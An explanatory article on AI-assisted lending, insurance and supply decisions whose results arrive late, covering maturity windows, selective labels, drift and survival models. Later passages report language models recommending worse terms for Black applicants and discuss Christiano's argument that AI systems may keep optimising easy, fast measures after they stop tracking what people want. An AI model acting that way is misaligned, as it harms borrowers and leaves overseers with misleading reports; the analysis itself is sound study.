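# Delegating Lending, Insurance and Supply Decisions to AI When Results Arrive Late

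## Decisions whose results arrive months or years later

Lenders, insurers and supply-chain managers have used computed rules for decades to help decide whom to lend to, what to charge for cover and how much stock to buy. The results of these decisions arrive months or years later. Delegating one of them to AI means letting a system recommend the decision, make it, or make it and carry it out. AI here includes statistical scoring formulas, machine-learning models and agents built on language models, and evidence about one of these often does not apply to another.

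In an invented but ordinary case, a couple in Ohio apply for a thirty-year mortgage in March 2022. Their lender enters the application into Desktop Underwriter (DU), Fannie Mae's automated system. Fannie Mae is a US company under government conservatorship that buys home loans from lenders and guarantees the payments on them to investors. DU returns a favourable recommendation, the lender makes the loan, and Fannie Mae buys it. The couple pay on time for three years. In the summer of 2025 one of them loses a job, and by the end of the year they have defaulted.

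The *outcome delay* is the time between a decision and the result used to judge it, here about three and three-quarter years. A lender that wants to score its system sooner sets a *maturity window*, a period after which it counts each decision as good or bad, for example by whether the borrower defaulted within 12 months. The same approval of the Ohio loan counts as a success under a 12-month window and a failure under a 48-month window.

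Analysts also group loans by *vintage*, meaning all the loans or policies that a company issued in the same period, and follow each group as it ages, because a portfolio of young loans nearly always looks healthier than an old one. At the end of 2023, the couple's loan had a *censored outcome*, meaning that its final result was unknown because the loan was still running. It was good so far but could still go bad. If DU had turned the couple down and no one else had lent to them, there would have been no result at all. Statisticians call this gap *selective labels*, meaning that results exist only for the cases that the system accepted.

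### How long the wait lasts

The risk of default on a US mortgage typically peaks in the third to fifth year after the loan begins, according to Fannie Mae's *2025 Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors. The timing varies with the economy and with how long foreclosure takes. A 12-month window therefore closes at least a year before the usual peak starts. Waiting for the contract to run out is hardly better, because borrowers often repay early, which makes the contractual term a poor guide to how long a loan will last.

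Figures on loan modifications in the same filing illustrate the definitions. When a borrower falls into difficulty, Fannie Mae may offer to change the loan's terms permanently, aiming to cut the monthly payment by 20%. It then reports the share of modified loans that were up to date or paid off after one year and after two years. Modifications are decisions about borrowers already in trouble, not approvals by DU, but their results are recorded the same way.

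| Quarter of modification | Up to date or paid off after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 75% | 82% |
| Q2 2023 | 72% | 80% |
| Q3 2023 | 69% | 79% |
| Q4 2023 | 63% | 75% |
| Q1 2024 | 64% | not yet known |
| Q2 2024 | 62% | not yet known |
| Q3 2024 | 60% | not yet known |
| Q4 2024 | 59% | not yet known |

Each row is a vintage and each column a maturity window. The loans from the first quarter of 2023 lead those from the fourth quarter by 12 percentage points at one year, but by only 7 at two years. The second column is blank for 2024 because none of those vintages had completed two years when the filing's data ended in December 2025. At that point, anyone comparing the 2024 modifications with those of 2023 had only the one-year figures to use, and within 2023 the gap between vintages was larger at one year than at two.

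Checking the paperwork also takes time. Fannie Mae makes lenders buy back loans that broke its rules. At the end of 2025, the latest twelve-month period of loan deliveries for which it had issued substantially all of its buyback demands was the one that ended in April, eight months earlier.

For other kinds of decision, the contract sets a minimum delay, and the actual wait varies widely between firms. A lender learns the full result of a two-year personal loan after two years, though it sees the first missed payment within weeks. An early sign used in place of the final result is called a *surrogate measure*. Fannie Mae's managers similarly watch the rate of serious delinquency as an indicator of future losses. A corporate borrower may hold a revolving facility, which lets it draw, repay and draw again up to a limit. The lender can watch the company's accounts throughout, but it learns whether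 the credit was good only when the facility ends or the company fails. It also has far fewer such borrowers to learn from than a credit-card issuer has cardholders.

Insurers judge their pricing by the *loss ratio*, which is claims divided by the premiums earned for the same cover. If a company sells one-year policies from January to December, the last of them expires at the end of the following year, so the loss ratio for those policies cannot be final until at least 24 months after the first sale. In short-tail insurance, such as cover for property damage, customers usually report claims soon after the event, so the wait is not much longer than 24 months. In long-tail insurance, such as liability for injuries or professional mistakes, a claim can emerge years after the policy expires and then be disputed for years more.

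The results of stock orders arrive sooner. The delay is the *lead time*, between placing the order and receiving the goods, plus the time it takes to sell them. A retailer that orders coats with a ten-week lead time for a twelve-week season learns after 22 weeks whether it bought too many. Supplier contracts run longer, and a buyer who picks a supplier for its reliability in a crisis may reach the end of the contract without a crisis to test that choice.

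### Advising, deciding and acting

How much a late result matters depends on how much of the decision people have delegated. When they delegate the least, the system advises and a person decides. At Univest, a bank in the US mid-Atlantic region, AI extracts and summarises data from complicated tax returns, but the head of its mortgage business told WTOP's *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem* that a human makes the decision. EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet, reported in 2026 that the Egyptian lender MNT-Halan has a tool that shows staff each month which overdue loans to chase. From April 2027, an Egyptian rule will require consumer finance companies to consult a credit bureau's score before they approve financing, though they will remain free, at least formally, to disagree with it.

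At the next degree of delegation, a system decides within limits that people have set. This is *automated underwriting* in the strict sense: a computed rule accepts, refuses or prices the loan, and no person considers the individual case. WTOP reports that the US mortgage lender Better puts its median decision time at two minutes and 24 seconds, compared with up to 45 days for a traditional process. Faster decisions do not make defaults happen sooner, so lenders issue more loans before they see the first results. The theory of delayed learning covers the arithmetic of this problem.

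When the most is delegated to AI, the system makes the decision and also acts on it, by sending the offer, paying out the money or placing the order. Software that carries out several steps like this, usually built around a language model, is called an *agent*. EnterpriseAM reports that Klivvr, an Egyptian fintech company, expects to soon let AI agents make underwriting decisions without human approval. This plan has no track record yet, and it covers only the approval, not the release of funds.

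Bankers in the same market are warier, and they worry more about who is accountable for a failure than about accuracy. Todd Wilcox, chief executive of HSBC Egypt, said that if an AI model's judgement caused a bank to fail, it would be hard to defend that to depositors.

DU does not fit neatly into any one of these degrees. Fannie Mae's *The mortgage industry’s leading underwriting system* describes it as a tool that helps lenders assess credit risk and establishes whether a loan is eligible for sale. Its credit assessment is advice to the lender, but its finding on eligibility is much closer to a decision, and a lender that depends on selling its loans will find that finding hard to ignore. Fannie Mae also buys loans that people have underwritten by hand, but lenders ran the substantial majority of its 2025 purchases through DU and most of the rest through another company's automated system.

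A tool can also move from one degree of delegation to the next without anyone choosing it. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes a hypothetical example. A bank buys software for "spreading", which means copying a company's accounts into a standard format. The software begins to flag how close the borrower is to breaching its covenants, the financial promises in the loan contract, and then drafts passages of the credit memorandum. Portfolio managers come to rely on its alerts, and risk ratings start to move with its output. By then it is part of the underwriting, although nobody has updated the credit policy or tested the tool for that purpose. This is a lawyer's scenario and not a documented case, and the article doesn't estimate how many banks it fits. It is still plausible, and a bank in this position may be unable to tell anyone judging the loans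 later when its staff stopped making the decision.

### Three kinds of system, and where lenders use them

The oldest kind is the *scoring model*. A common form adds up a borrower's characteristics, each multiplied by a weight, and converts the sum *z* into a probability:

P(default within 12 months) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A borrower with *z* = −3 has a predicted default risk of about 4.7%, and one with *z* = −2 about 11.9%. The analysts find the weights by fitting the formula to old loans whose results they know. The maturity window is therefore part of the model. A formula for 12-month default does not directly predict default in the fourth year, and analysts can fit it only to loans at least 12 months old.

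A *machine-learning model* does the same job with a more flexible function, such as one that adds together the outputs of several hundred small decision trees. It can pick up combinations of traits that a weighted sum misses. It still has to learn from past results, so it is subject to the same delay, and a refusal based on it is harder to explain to the applicant.

A *language-model agent* is built on a model trained to predict text. Unless someone has trained it further on repayment records, its assessments of borrowers are not fitted to past defaults. The lender then has no historical error rate to use while it waits to see whether borrowers repay.

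In 2026, scoring models are used throughout consumer lending and are still spreading. Tanmeyah, an Egyptian microfinance lender, is introducing its own, built on credit-bureau data. The most consequential report on machine learning came from WTOP, which stated that Fannie Mae had added machine-learning models to DU in January 2026. Fannie Mae's own publications do not confirm this. Its *DU for Government Loans Integration Impact Memo* (2026), which accompanied that month's release, covers changes for two federal housing programmes. Its *There's More to Mortgages than Credit Scores* (2026), a fact sheet from the same month, describes a proprietary risk assessment "modeled directly on our loans" that replaced the credit score inside DU in 2000, and does not mention machine learning. The press report could still be right, since a company can change the kind of model it uses and still call it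 proprietary. The fact sheet is also hard to reconcile with WTOP's description of the older DU as merely checking applications against criteria, because a risk model fitted to past loans does more than that.

Fannie Mae has documented two changes to the minimum standard in Desktop Underwriter (DU), its automated underwriting system. *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.0 November Update* (2025) announced that a minimum standard drawn from DU's own assessment would replace the fixed minimum credit score of 620. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* predicted a negligible effect on approvals. The following June, Fannie Mae changed the risk assessment and the minimum standard again. *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.1 June Update* (2026) predicted a "moderate reduction" in favourable recommendations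 and said such updates were based on the latest market conditions and loan performance data. The oldest loans under the November rule were then a little over seven months old, so the data behind the June change cannot have included mature results for them.

Other lenders have also been adopting machine learning, though counts are scarce. In April 2026 Fannie Mae (2026) issued a governance framework for the use of AI and machine learning by companies that sell it loans or collect payments on them. *Fannie, Freddie AI Rules Raise Stakes For Mortgage Lenders* (Palfreyman, 2026) describes both as embedded in US mortgage lending, from first contact with the borrower to the handling of losses. Palfreyman is a lawyer writing about the new rules, so this is a practitioner's impression.

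Lenders have so far used language models mostly for documents and conversation. In corporate lending, Legal 500 reports, AI tools review financial statements, summarise borrowers' documents and help to draft the credit memorandum. US guidance on model risk, which regulators revised in April 2026, does not cover generative or agentic tools. Better's application for loan officers uses ChatGPT to hold a conversation about a credit decision, though a conventional model may make the decision itself. In Egypt, central bank rules effectively stop banks from sending customer data to cloud services such as ChatGPT or Claude, so lenders that experiment with AI run smaller open-source models on their own servers, according to the head of the software company Synapse Analytics. The performance of the strongest models is therefore a poor guide to how well those lenders' models perform.

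Some faults can be found before any results arrive. Researchers at Lehigh University found in 2024 that several language models recommended refusing Black applicants, or charging them more, when their applications were otherwise identical to those of white applicants. The difference seemed to vanish when the researchers told the models to disregard race. Lenders' own systems may behave differently, and vendors have since replaced the 2024 models, but a lender could run the same kind of test before making any loans because it needs no repayment data.

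Synapse says that its clients approve up to five times more customers with 40% fewer bad loans. EnterpriseAM repeats the claim without saying how long the loans had been outstanding when the bad ones were counted. Growth alone can produce a figure like that, because new loans have had less time to go bad. Suppose a lender has 1,000 old loans, of which 5% have gone bad, and adds 4,000 new ones of the same quality, of which only 1% have gone bad so far. It now has 90 bad loans out of 5,000, or 1.8%. Its bad-loan rate has fallen by almost two-thirds, although its lending has not improved. Synapse's clients may well be choosing borrowers better, but to show it, the company would have to compare older and newer loans at the same age.

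### A good system and a sound decision

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, and 20 of them default. The model's predictions were accurate on average. The 20 defaults do not show that those approvals were mistakes, because some loans will default even when the risk really was 2% at approval. The other 980 approvals were not necessarily sound either. One of those borrowers may have got a loan because the system misread an income of $40,000 as $400,000, and then repaid it with an inheritance.

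Assessing whether a system performs well on average requires statistics on many decisions, with mature results and a fair comparison. A *retrospective judgement* assesses whether one past decision was sound, given what was known at the time and what followed, and it requires the file on that case. After a corporate default, as Legal 500 points out, people will ask what the AI reviewed, ignored and assumed, and where human judgement came in. A bank that kept the inputs and the exact version of a scoring model can rerun it and get the same number. An agent may take a different path on a second attempt, so reviewers must rely on whatever log the bank kept the first time. Monitoring tools complicate the matter further, because each alert leaves a dated record that the lender's systems had flagged a problem, whether or not anyone read it.

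Fannie Mae's rules only partly separate whether a loan was properly underwritten from whether the borrower kept up the payments. Fannie Mae bases its demands that lenders buy back defective loans on whether the loans met its requirements, and by the end of 2025 it had made such demands on 0.45% of the loans delivered in the year to April. But a lender can escape liability for many underwriting violations once the borrower has made 36 consecutive monthly payments with minimal delinquencies. The Ohio couple had made their 36 payments by the spring of 2025, a few months before the job loss. If their lender had overstated their income in 2022, it would probably no longer have been liable by the time they defaulted.

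## What theory says about learning from late and missing results

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 personal loans a month and replaces its scoring model in January. Under the old model, 5% of borrowers defaulted within 12 months. Under the new one, 6% will, though nobody knows that yet. The following January, the first month's loans reach 12 months, and the lender counts 600 defaults where it expected 500. If the true rate were still 5%, chance would typically move the count by about 22 (the standard error, √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95)). The gap of 100 is more than four times as large, so the lender can be confident that the default rate has risen.

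By then the lender has made 120,000 loans with the new model. An extra 1% of them, or 1,200 loans, will default. If each default costs $6,000, the lender loses $7.2 million. Some of those defaults haven't happened yet, but withdrawing the model can't prevent them because the borrowers already have the money.

A lender that makes 500 loans a month is worse placed. Its first vintage would show about 30 defaults instead of 25, with a standard error of about 5, which proves nothing. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of catching the change, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of matured loans it needs is

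n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.06 × 0.94)) / 0.01]² ≈ 3,100

That is a little over six months of lending, and the last of those loans takes another year to mature. The lender therefore waits about 18 months and still has a one-in-five chance of missing the change.

More generally, a lender that makes *v* loans a month and uses a maturity window of *M* months will have made about *vM* + *n* loans before it can detect the problem. For the large lender that is 120,000 + 3,100, and for the small one 6,000 + 3,100. Better statistics can reduce only *n*, so they hardly help the large lender, because its exposure comes almost entirely from the window. If automation doubled the large lender's volume to 20,000 loans a month, it would have 240,000 loans outstanding when the first vintage matured.

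Smaller deteriorations take many more loans to detect, because *n* grows roughly with the inverse square of the change. Either lender needs about 296,000 matured loans to detect a rise from 5.0% to 5.1%. The large lender would wait three and a half years for that many, and the small one about fifty years.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the lender knows the old default rate exactly and tests only once. If it tested every new monthly vintage separately at the 5% level, a sound model would set off at least one false alarm in 46% of years. The figures also assume that nothing else has changed, yet results can worsen by a similar proportion from one vintage to the next. For example, the one-year failure rate of Fannie Mae's modified loans rose by about a fifth between the last two quarterly vintages of 2023. A lender that sees 600 defaults instead of 500 therefore knows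 that its loans have got worse, but not yet whether the model is the cause.

### The applicants a lender turns down

So far every loan has eventually produced a result. Refused applications never do. Let *X* be the information in an application, let *D* = 1 if the lender approves it, and let *Y* = 1 if the borrower defaults. The lender observes *Y* only when *D* = 1. It can therefore estimate the default rate among approved applicants with a given *X*, but to decide about new applicants it needs the rate among all of them:

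P(Y=1 | X) = P(Y=1 | X, D=1) × P(D=1 | X) + P(Y=1 | X, D=0) × P(D=0 | X)

The term P(Y=1 | X, D=0) is the rate at which refused applicants would have defaulted if they had received loans, and lenders have no record of it. Without further assumptions, a lender that approves 60% of applicants and sees 5% of those borrowers default can conclude only that between 3% and 43% of all its applicants would have defaulted if they had all received loans.

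This means a lender eventually learns of a model's bad approvals, through defaults, but never of its bad refusals. If a model wrongly treats self-employed people as high risk, the lender refuses them and, however long it waits, gets no repayment records that would reveal the mistake. In the worked example, the lender discovered its mistake because the new model was too lenient. If the model had instead refused 1,000 good borrowers a month, the first vintage might have looked better than usual.

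*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as its main example, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that person. Garg, Balachandar and Pierson describe the same problem in medical testing and lending. The problem is worse when the person deciding knew something that the file omits. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files. A loan officer interviews them, approves the 500 who seem to have secure jobs and refuses the rest. The approved half default at 4%, and the refused half would have defaulted at 20%. A model fitted to the officer's records predicts a 4% default rate for all 1,000. If the lender then replaces the officer with the model, the model will approve everyone and 12% of them will default, which the lender will discover a year later.

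Statisticians can correct for the missing results by giving extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. This requires two assumptions. The file must contain everything relevant to default that influenced the decision, and the lender must have approved at least some applicants of every type. Human underwriters tend to violate the first assumption because they act on impressions they don't write down. A fixed computed rule satisfies the first if the lender has kept all the inputs, but it violates the second because it approves nobody below the cut-off. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when no information is missing from the file, and violations of the second assumption may be part of the reason.

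That paper proposes that when experts consistently make the same decision about a type of case, the analyst should add that decision to the training data in place of the missing result. A lender, for example, would treat applicants whom every underwriter refuses as though they had defaulted. The method is reasonable if the underwriters agree because they are right, but if they share a prejudice, the model will learn it.

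Lakkaraju and colleagues' own method, *contraction*, uses differences in leniency between decision-makers to avoid guessing what refused people would have done. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applicants at random, and one approves 900 while the other approves 700. An analyst takes the lenient officer's 900 loans, whose results are known, and has the model reject the 200 it rates riskiest. The analyst then compares the remaining 700 with the strict officer's 700. If fewer of the model's 700 defaulted, the model chose better than the strict officer at the same approval rate. The comparison is fair even if the officers used information that isn't in the file, but it depends on the random assignment and provides no information about the 100 people whom the lenient officer refused.

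Contraction also depends on having several people who disagree. A lender that has moved entirely to automated underwriting has a single decision-maker, so it can't use the method. It could approve some applicants at random to recover the missing results, but this would cause some extra defaults.

### Old results and new applicants

Outcome delay matters more when there is *drift*, meaning that the mix of applicants changes or that the same characteristics come to carry a different risk. A lender can see changes in its applicants immediately, such as a rise in the share who are self-employed. But it can't see a change in how often self-employed borrowers repay until the results arrive.

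Suppose a lender refits its model in January 2026. The newest full year of loans with 12-month results is 2024, so the average loan in the data is 18 months old. If the lender keeps the model all year, by December it will be scoring people who apply 30 months after the average borrower in the data. If the default rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a month, a model that fitted the 2024 loans perfectly will understate risk by 0.9 points in January and 1.5 points in December. This is about the same error as the bad model's in the worked example, and the lender could not tell from a count of defaults alone which problem it had.

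Refitting more often helps only up to a point. If the lender refitted every month using just the newest mature vintage, the gap would shrink to about 0.6 points and stay there, because the newest usable loan is always a year old. The small lender would then fit its model to 500 loans and about 25 defaults. Adding older vintages would make the estimates steadier but more out of date.

It is also unclear whether a model should learn from each result as soon as it arrives. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*, Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024) compared models that update after every labelled case with models that wait and retrain on a large batch. They used generated data with deliberate drift and about 6.5 million bank transactions, fewer than 0.1% of them fraudulent. When labels arrived late, constant updating was not the better option, and well-tuned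 batch models could predict more accurately. Fraud labels usually arrive in days or weeks, so the study is only indirect evidence about loans.

In both fraud detection and lending, bad results can arrive sooner than good ones. Banks learn of most frauds quickly, but can confirm that a transaction was genuine only after a fixed period has passed. Similarly, a borrower can default in month three, but a lender can't record "no default within 12 months" until month 12. If the lender trains a model on whatever results it has so far, the share of defaults in its newest data will be far too high.

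### How many results a model needs

Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, tries to measure exactly how much a delay costs a learner. His setting is a model that sorts cases into two classes, with labels that arrive after a random delay or not at all before a window *W* closes. Learning theory already has a measure of how flexible a family of models is, the VC dimension *d*, which is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible combination. More flexible families need more data. Gaikwad divides *d* by the *effective coverage* η, the share of the information in the labels that reaches the learner by the end of the window:

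Delay Complexity Dimension = d / η(W)

He proves that, on the hardest problems of this kind, any learning method needs a number of cases at least proportional to (d/η)/ε² to come within ε of the best achievable error rate.

The useful part is how η is built. If a fraction *q* of labels arrives in time, and this fraction is the same for every type of case, then

η = q + (1 − q) × s

where *s* is the share of the uncertainty about a label that its failure to arrive removes. If half the labels arrive and silence means nothing, η is 0.5 and the learner needs twice as many cases. If silence settles the matter, η is 1 and the delay costs nothing. For a lender, eleven months without a default is strong evidence that a loan will pass its 12-month test, while one month without a default is weak evidence. The value of *s* can also be negative, because labels that arrive early may be so unrepresentative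 that the missing ones mislead.

In simulations where half the labels arrived in time, making the absence of a label highly informative cut the number of cases needed by a factor of 1.87, close to the theoretical prediction of 1.73. Gaikwad also used about 16 million advertising clicks from the company Criteo, where a purchase could come up to 30 days after a click. His estimates imply that about 45% of the label information was available after 12 hours and 98% after 30 days. He measured models by AUC, which in lending is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A score of 0.5 equals guessing and 1 is perfect. With short windows, a model that treated the early labels as final scored about 0.02 lower than one that had the final labels, but the difference disappeared by 30 days.

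Another of his results supports lenders' existing practice of waiting before they use labels. When early labels are often wrong and the total time for collecting data is fixed, a moderate wait can work better than using labels immediately. In his simulation, the excess error fell from 0.068 with no wait to almost zero with a wait of six time units, then rose again as usable cases ran out. A lender choosing between a three-month and a 12-month window faces the same trade-off, though the simulation can't determine which window is better for that lender.

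However, the theory does not closely match lending. It assumes that the population never changes, which rules out drift. Gaikwad shows that one method can match his lower bound, but it needs an accurate estimate of how likely each unseen label is to be positive, and how to obtain one from censored data is an open problem. His proof covers a family of problems where the two classes are equally common. On those problems, his measure is never far from the simpler *d*/*q*, which ignores silence. The two measures can differ greatly when one class is rare, as default is, and it is unknown whether any method achieves the better rate in that case.

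Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, test the effect of delay on real credit data. They work at zypl.ai, which develops synthetic-data generators, but they do not evaluate its products here. They assembled 19 public datasets covering 1.24 million loans, firms and card accounts, and replayed each as a stream of applications. A model fitted only to the results that have matured so far scores each application as it arrives, and the score is never revised. In the standard setting, a result matures after 1,000 further applications, and the model is refitted whenever ten more defaults have come in.

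They ran two untuned models, a scoring model and a machine-learning model built from decision trees. The average AUC depended heavily on how many matured results each model had learned from:

| Matured results available | Scoring model | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 0.606 | 0.600 |
| 100–299 | 0.684 | 0.667 |
| 300–999 | 0.702 | 0.717 |
| 1,000–2,999 | 0.722 | 0.761 |
| 3,000–9,999 | 0.721 | 0.774 |
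| 10,000 or more | 0.704 | 0.743 |

The rows cover different sets of datasets, so the dip in the bottom row does not mean that more data made the models worse. Within each row, both models scored the same applications, so their results can be compared fairly. A lender starting with no data and making 500 loans a month would have 500 mature results after a year, too few for the more complicated model to help much. A lender making 10,000 loans a month would see the advantage from its first vintage.

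An ordinary test, which trains on a random 70% of the loans and ignores the delay, exaggerates that advantage. On the same data, the machine-learning model led by 0.060 in the ordinary test and by 0.036 in the delayed stream, and on three datasets it led in the ordinary test but trailed in the delayed stream. Splitting the loans by date doesn't fully solve the problem. Liashkov and colleagues point to a benchmark that trains models on loans issued before 2016 and tests them on loans from 2016, with no gap between. A lender in January 2016 could not have used the results of loans made in late 2015, because they were not yet known.

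Shortening the delay from 1,000 applications to 250 raised the average AUC by only 0.002, but this does not show that delay hardly matters. In the worked example, the large lender makes 1,000 loans in three days and the small one in two months, while the real wait for results is a year. More importantly, the benchmark stores every dataset in a fixed random order because most of the sources have no dates. There is therefore no drift, and old results are as informative as recent ones. The experiment measures what a lender loses by having fewer results, but not what it loses because its results are old. It also leaves out refused applicants, since every row has an outcome.

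### Decisions that change the borrower

A loan can also change the borrower's credit record, which improves if they repay and worsens if they default. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study a kind of harm that appears only when the borrower next applies. The delay in the title is the time a lending policy takes to change the population of future applicants, and their model has no late labels.

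In their setting, a lender approves everyone above a score threshold, which can differ between two groups, and chooses how to weigh fairness against its own losses. On existing data, a fairer policy costs the lender more. The authors ask whether this remains true once each policy has changed its borrowers' scores.

In one of their simulations, a default costs five times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender breaks even on an applicant with an 83% chance of repaying. An applicant with an 80% chance is slightly unprofitable, and a lender looking only at existing data refuses her, giving up the chance that she becomes profitable later. If the lender approves her and she repays, her score rises by 75 points and she may be profitable next time. If she defaults, her score falls by 150 points and the lender can refuse her next time at no further cost.

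The main theorem generalises this. Suppose fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group, and approving a break-even applicant from that group leaves them, on average, cheaper for the lender than refusing them would. Then for every policy that gives fairness a weight below some positive level, there is a fairer policy that, in the changed population, is at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group and strictly better for one of them. If fairness instead means equalising the two groups, the result needs further conditions, because the lender may achieve equality by refusing more of the better-off group.

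The authors simulated 500,000 applicants using US credit scores and repayment rates for white and Black borrowers. Under the first definition of fairness, with the numbers above, policies with a fairness weight below about 0.19 were inferior. At that weight, the threshold for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the threshold for white applicants stayed the same. Under the equalising definition, ignoring fairness gave the lender the best result after the population had changed.

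These results compare the policies only in the changed population, so they omit what the lender loses on the marginal loans in the first round. That loss is zero at the break-even point and grows as the threshold falls below it. The model also covers a single round of change, takes the effects of repayment and default as given, and uses separate thresholds for each group, which the law may forbid in lending. The model proves that such harm can exist, but lenders would need evidence about their own borrowers to know whether it does.

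If it exists, it would take longer to appear than anything in the worked example, because a borrower has to repay, apply again and reach a second 12-month result, which takes at least two years. In the meantime, a lender's accuracy can improve even as applicants become less likely to repay. This happened to Black applicants in a deliberately extreme simulation where scores could fall after a default but never rise. The lender became more accurate because applicants who had defaulted now had lower scores, which made them easier to reject correctly.

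### When correcting errors late is good enough

Lenders have always learned from bad loans, and an error that costs $60 a loan need not be a disaster. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), gives a condition in *Low stakes alignment* under which learning from mistakes is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and what matters is average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When conditions change in such a situation, the system may perform badly for a while, but retraining will correct it before the losses add up to much.

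In his formal version, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, compared with the best available choice, and the latency, *k*, is the number of steps before the system can learn from a decision. He aims to keep the total shortfall over *T* decisions, relative to a system that does what people want, within a constant multiple of ρ*k*√*T*. Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average shortfall per decision would then shrink towards zero. This guarantee is useful only if ρ*k*, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. For real systems it is still a goal, because the known proofs cover simpler models than neural networks.

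If each month's lending counts as one decision, the large lender's latency is 12. In the worst possible month, all 10,000 loans would default at a cost of $60 million, so ρ*k* is $720 million. The new model cost $7.2 million, a hundredth of that. Missed first payments would expose a failure on the larger scale within weeks, well before the year was up. If the lender normally makes $200 a loan, the actual loss is 30% of a year's profit, which is painful but survivable. In terms of the lender's own finances, the worked example therefore comes close to meeting Christiano's condition.

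Retraining does not correct errors for every person or contract. When a lender wrongly refuses someone, no result ever arrives, so the latency is infinite and retraining on the lender's records will never fix that kind of error. Christiano's argument allows for a spell of poor performance after each change, but if conditions keep drifting, a model whose newest data are a year old never catches up. An insurer that prices liability cover may also replace its model every few years, before most of the claims that would have corrected it come in. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, a later restatement of the idea, assumes a latency of one to three months, which suits systems that get feedback quickly. Christiano concedes that the best decision may depend on facts that give no feedback for years. His answer is to aim for decisions that are as good as possible in expectation, which makes them depend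 on the judgment of whoever estimates the outcomes.

He also warns that many low-stakes decisions can be unsafe together, since a situation can deteriorate in thousands of small steps that people do not understand. The worked example fits this warning only in part. Each bad loan is unremarkable, but the lender can easily understand a default once it happens.

Christiano (2019) also predicts, in *What failure looks like*, that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". He argues that systems trained by trial and error improve fastest on goals with clear, quick scores. As they grow more capable, they keep raising those scores even after the scores stop tracking what people wanted. People notice for a time and choose better measures, but eventually the systems become too complicated for that, and the repairs are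 themselves judged by easy measures.

A 12-month default rate is such a measure. Suppose one type of loan has a default rate of 5% in the first year and 10% over its life, while another, with low initial payments, has rates of 3% and 15%. A model rewarded for low 12-month default will select the loan with low initial payments. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the monthly reports will improve in the meantime. It could easily happen with US mortgages, because defaults on them usually peak long after month 12.

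Christiano was writing about far more capable systems and about society as a whole, and he said in the discussion under the essay that his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe. Lending is also an easier case than most of those he had in mind. Lenders have used short-term default rates for decades, and they eventually see which loans failed in year four, so they can change the measure if it proves misleading. With a 48-month window, though, they can't make that correction until four years after the first such loan, and the data still won't include the people the model refused.

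## Estimating results before they are complete

A lender that judges its loans at 12 months already knows a good deal about them at six, because it has six months of payments and can see from older loans what usually happens in the next six. Lenders and insurers have several ways to combine these two kinds of evidence. All of them assume that new business resembles old business in some respect, and a new decision system can make that assumption false.

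### Following loans as they age

A *vintage curve* shows the share of a vintage that has defaulted by each month of age. To forecast an unfinished vintage, the lender extends its curve to follow the shape of older vintages' curves. If a fifth of 12-month defaults usually happen by month three, the lender would forecast that a vintage with 1.2% defaulted by month three will reach 6% by month 12.

This helps the large lender described earlier, which makes 10,000 loans a month and whose new model has raised the 12-month default rate from 5% to 6%. In April, its first vintage under the new model shows 120 defaults instead of the expected 100, with a standard error of about 10. This is only weak evidence that something is wrong. By June, three vintages have reached three months, with 360 defaults instead of the expected 300 and a standard error of 17, so the lender can be fairly confident that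 there is a problem. It has made 50,000 loans with the new model, rather than the 120,000 it would have made by waiting for 12-month results, so it loses $3 million rather than $7.2 million.

The forecast depends on the new model's borrowers defaulting on the same schedule as the old model's. If they default sooner but no more often, the curve will level off at 5%, and the lender will have withdrawn a sound model.

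A *survival model* works month by month and uses loans of every age. Its basic quantity is the *hazard rate*, the chance that a loan defaults in month *t* if it was still running and had not defaulted by the end of the month before:

h(t) = P(default in month t | still active after month t − 1)

If no one repays early, the chance of default within *M* months is

1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(M))

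Running loans contribute information on every month they have completed, so analysts can use them before their final outcomes are known. A loan that has survived seven months contributes (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(7)) to the likelihood, the quantity that analysts maximise when they fit the model. A loan that defaulted in month seven contributes the first six of those factors multiplied by h(7).

Suppose a lender has 10,000 loans that are a year old and 10,000 that are six months old, and calculates the hazard for each half-year instead of each month. In their first half-year, 150 of the older loans and 250 of the newer ones defaulted, so the hazard is 400/20,000, or 2%. Of the 9,850 older loans that remained, 197 defaulted in the second half-year, which is also 2%. The estimated 12-month default rate is therefore 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4.0%, whereas the older loans alone would have given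 3.5%.

Pooling the loans would be a mistake if a new model had approved the newer ones. The newer loans alone have a first-half hazard of 2.5%, which implies a 12-month rate of about 4.5%. Even that estimate uses the second-half hazard of loans the old model approved, because the lender has no other second-half data.

Lee and Lee (2025), in *A Behavioral Scorecard Model Using Survival Analysis*, applied the method to US mortgages from Freddie Mac, a company similar to Fannie Mae. Their data covered about 1.9 million loans issued from 2018 to 2021, with monthly records for each. They counted a loan as bad once it was 60 days behind and followed each loan for up to 36 months. Of the 2019 loans, 5.7% went bad, compared with 2.7% of the 2020 loans, probably because more of the 2019 borrowers were already repaying when the pandemic hit. A forecast that assumed the 2020 loans would follow the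 same pattern as the 2019 loans would have predicted about twice as many bad loans as occurred.

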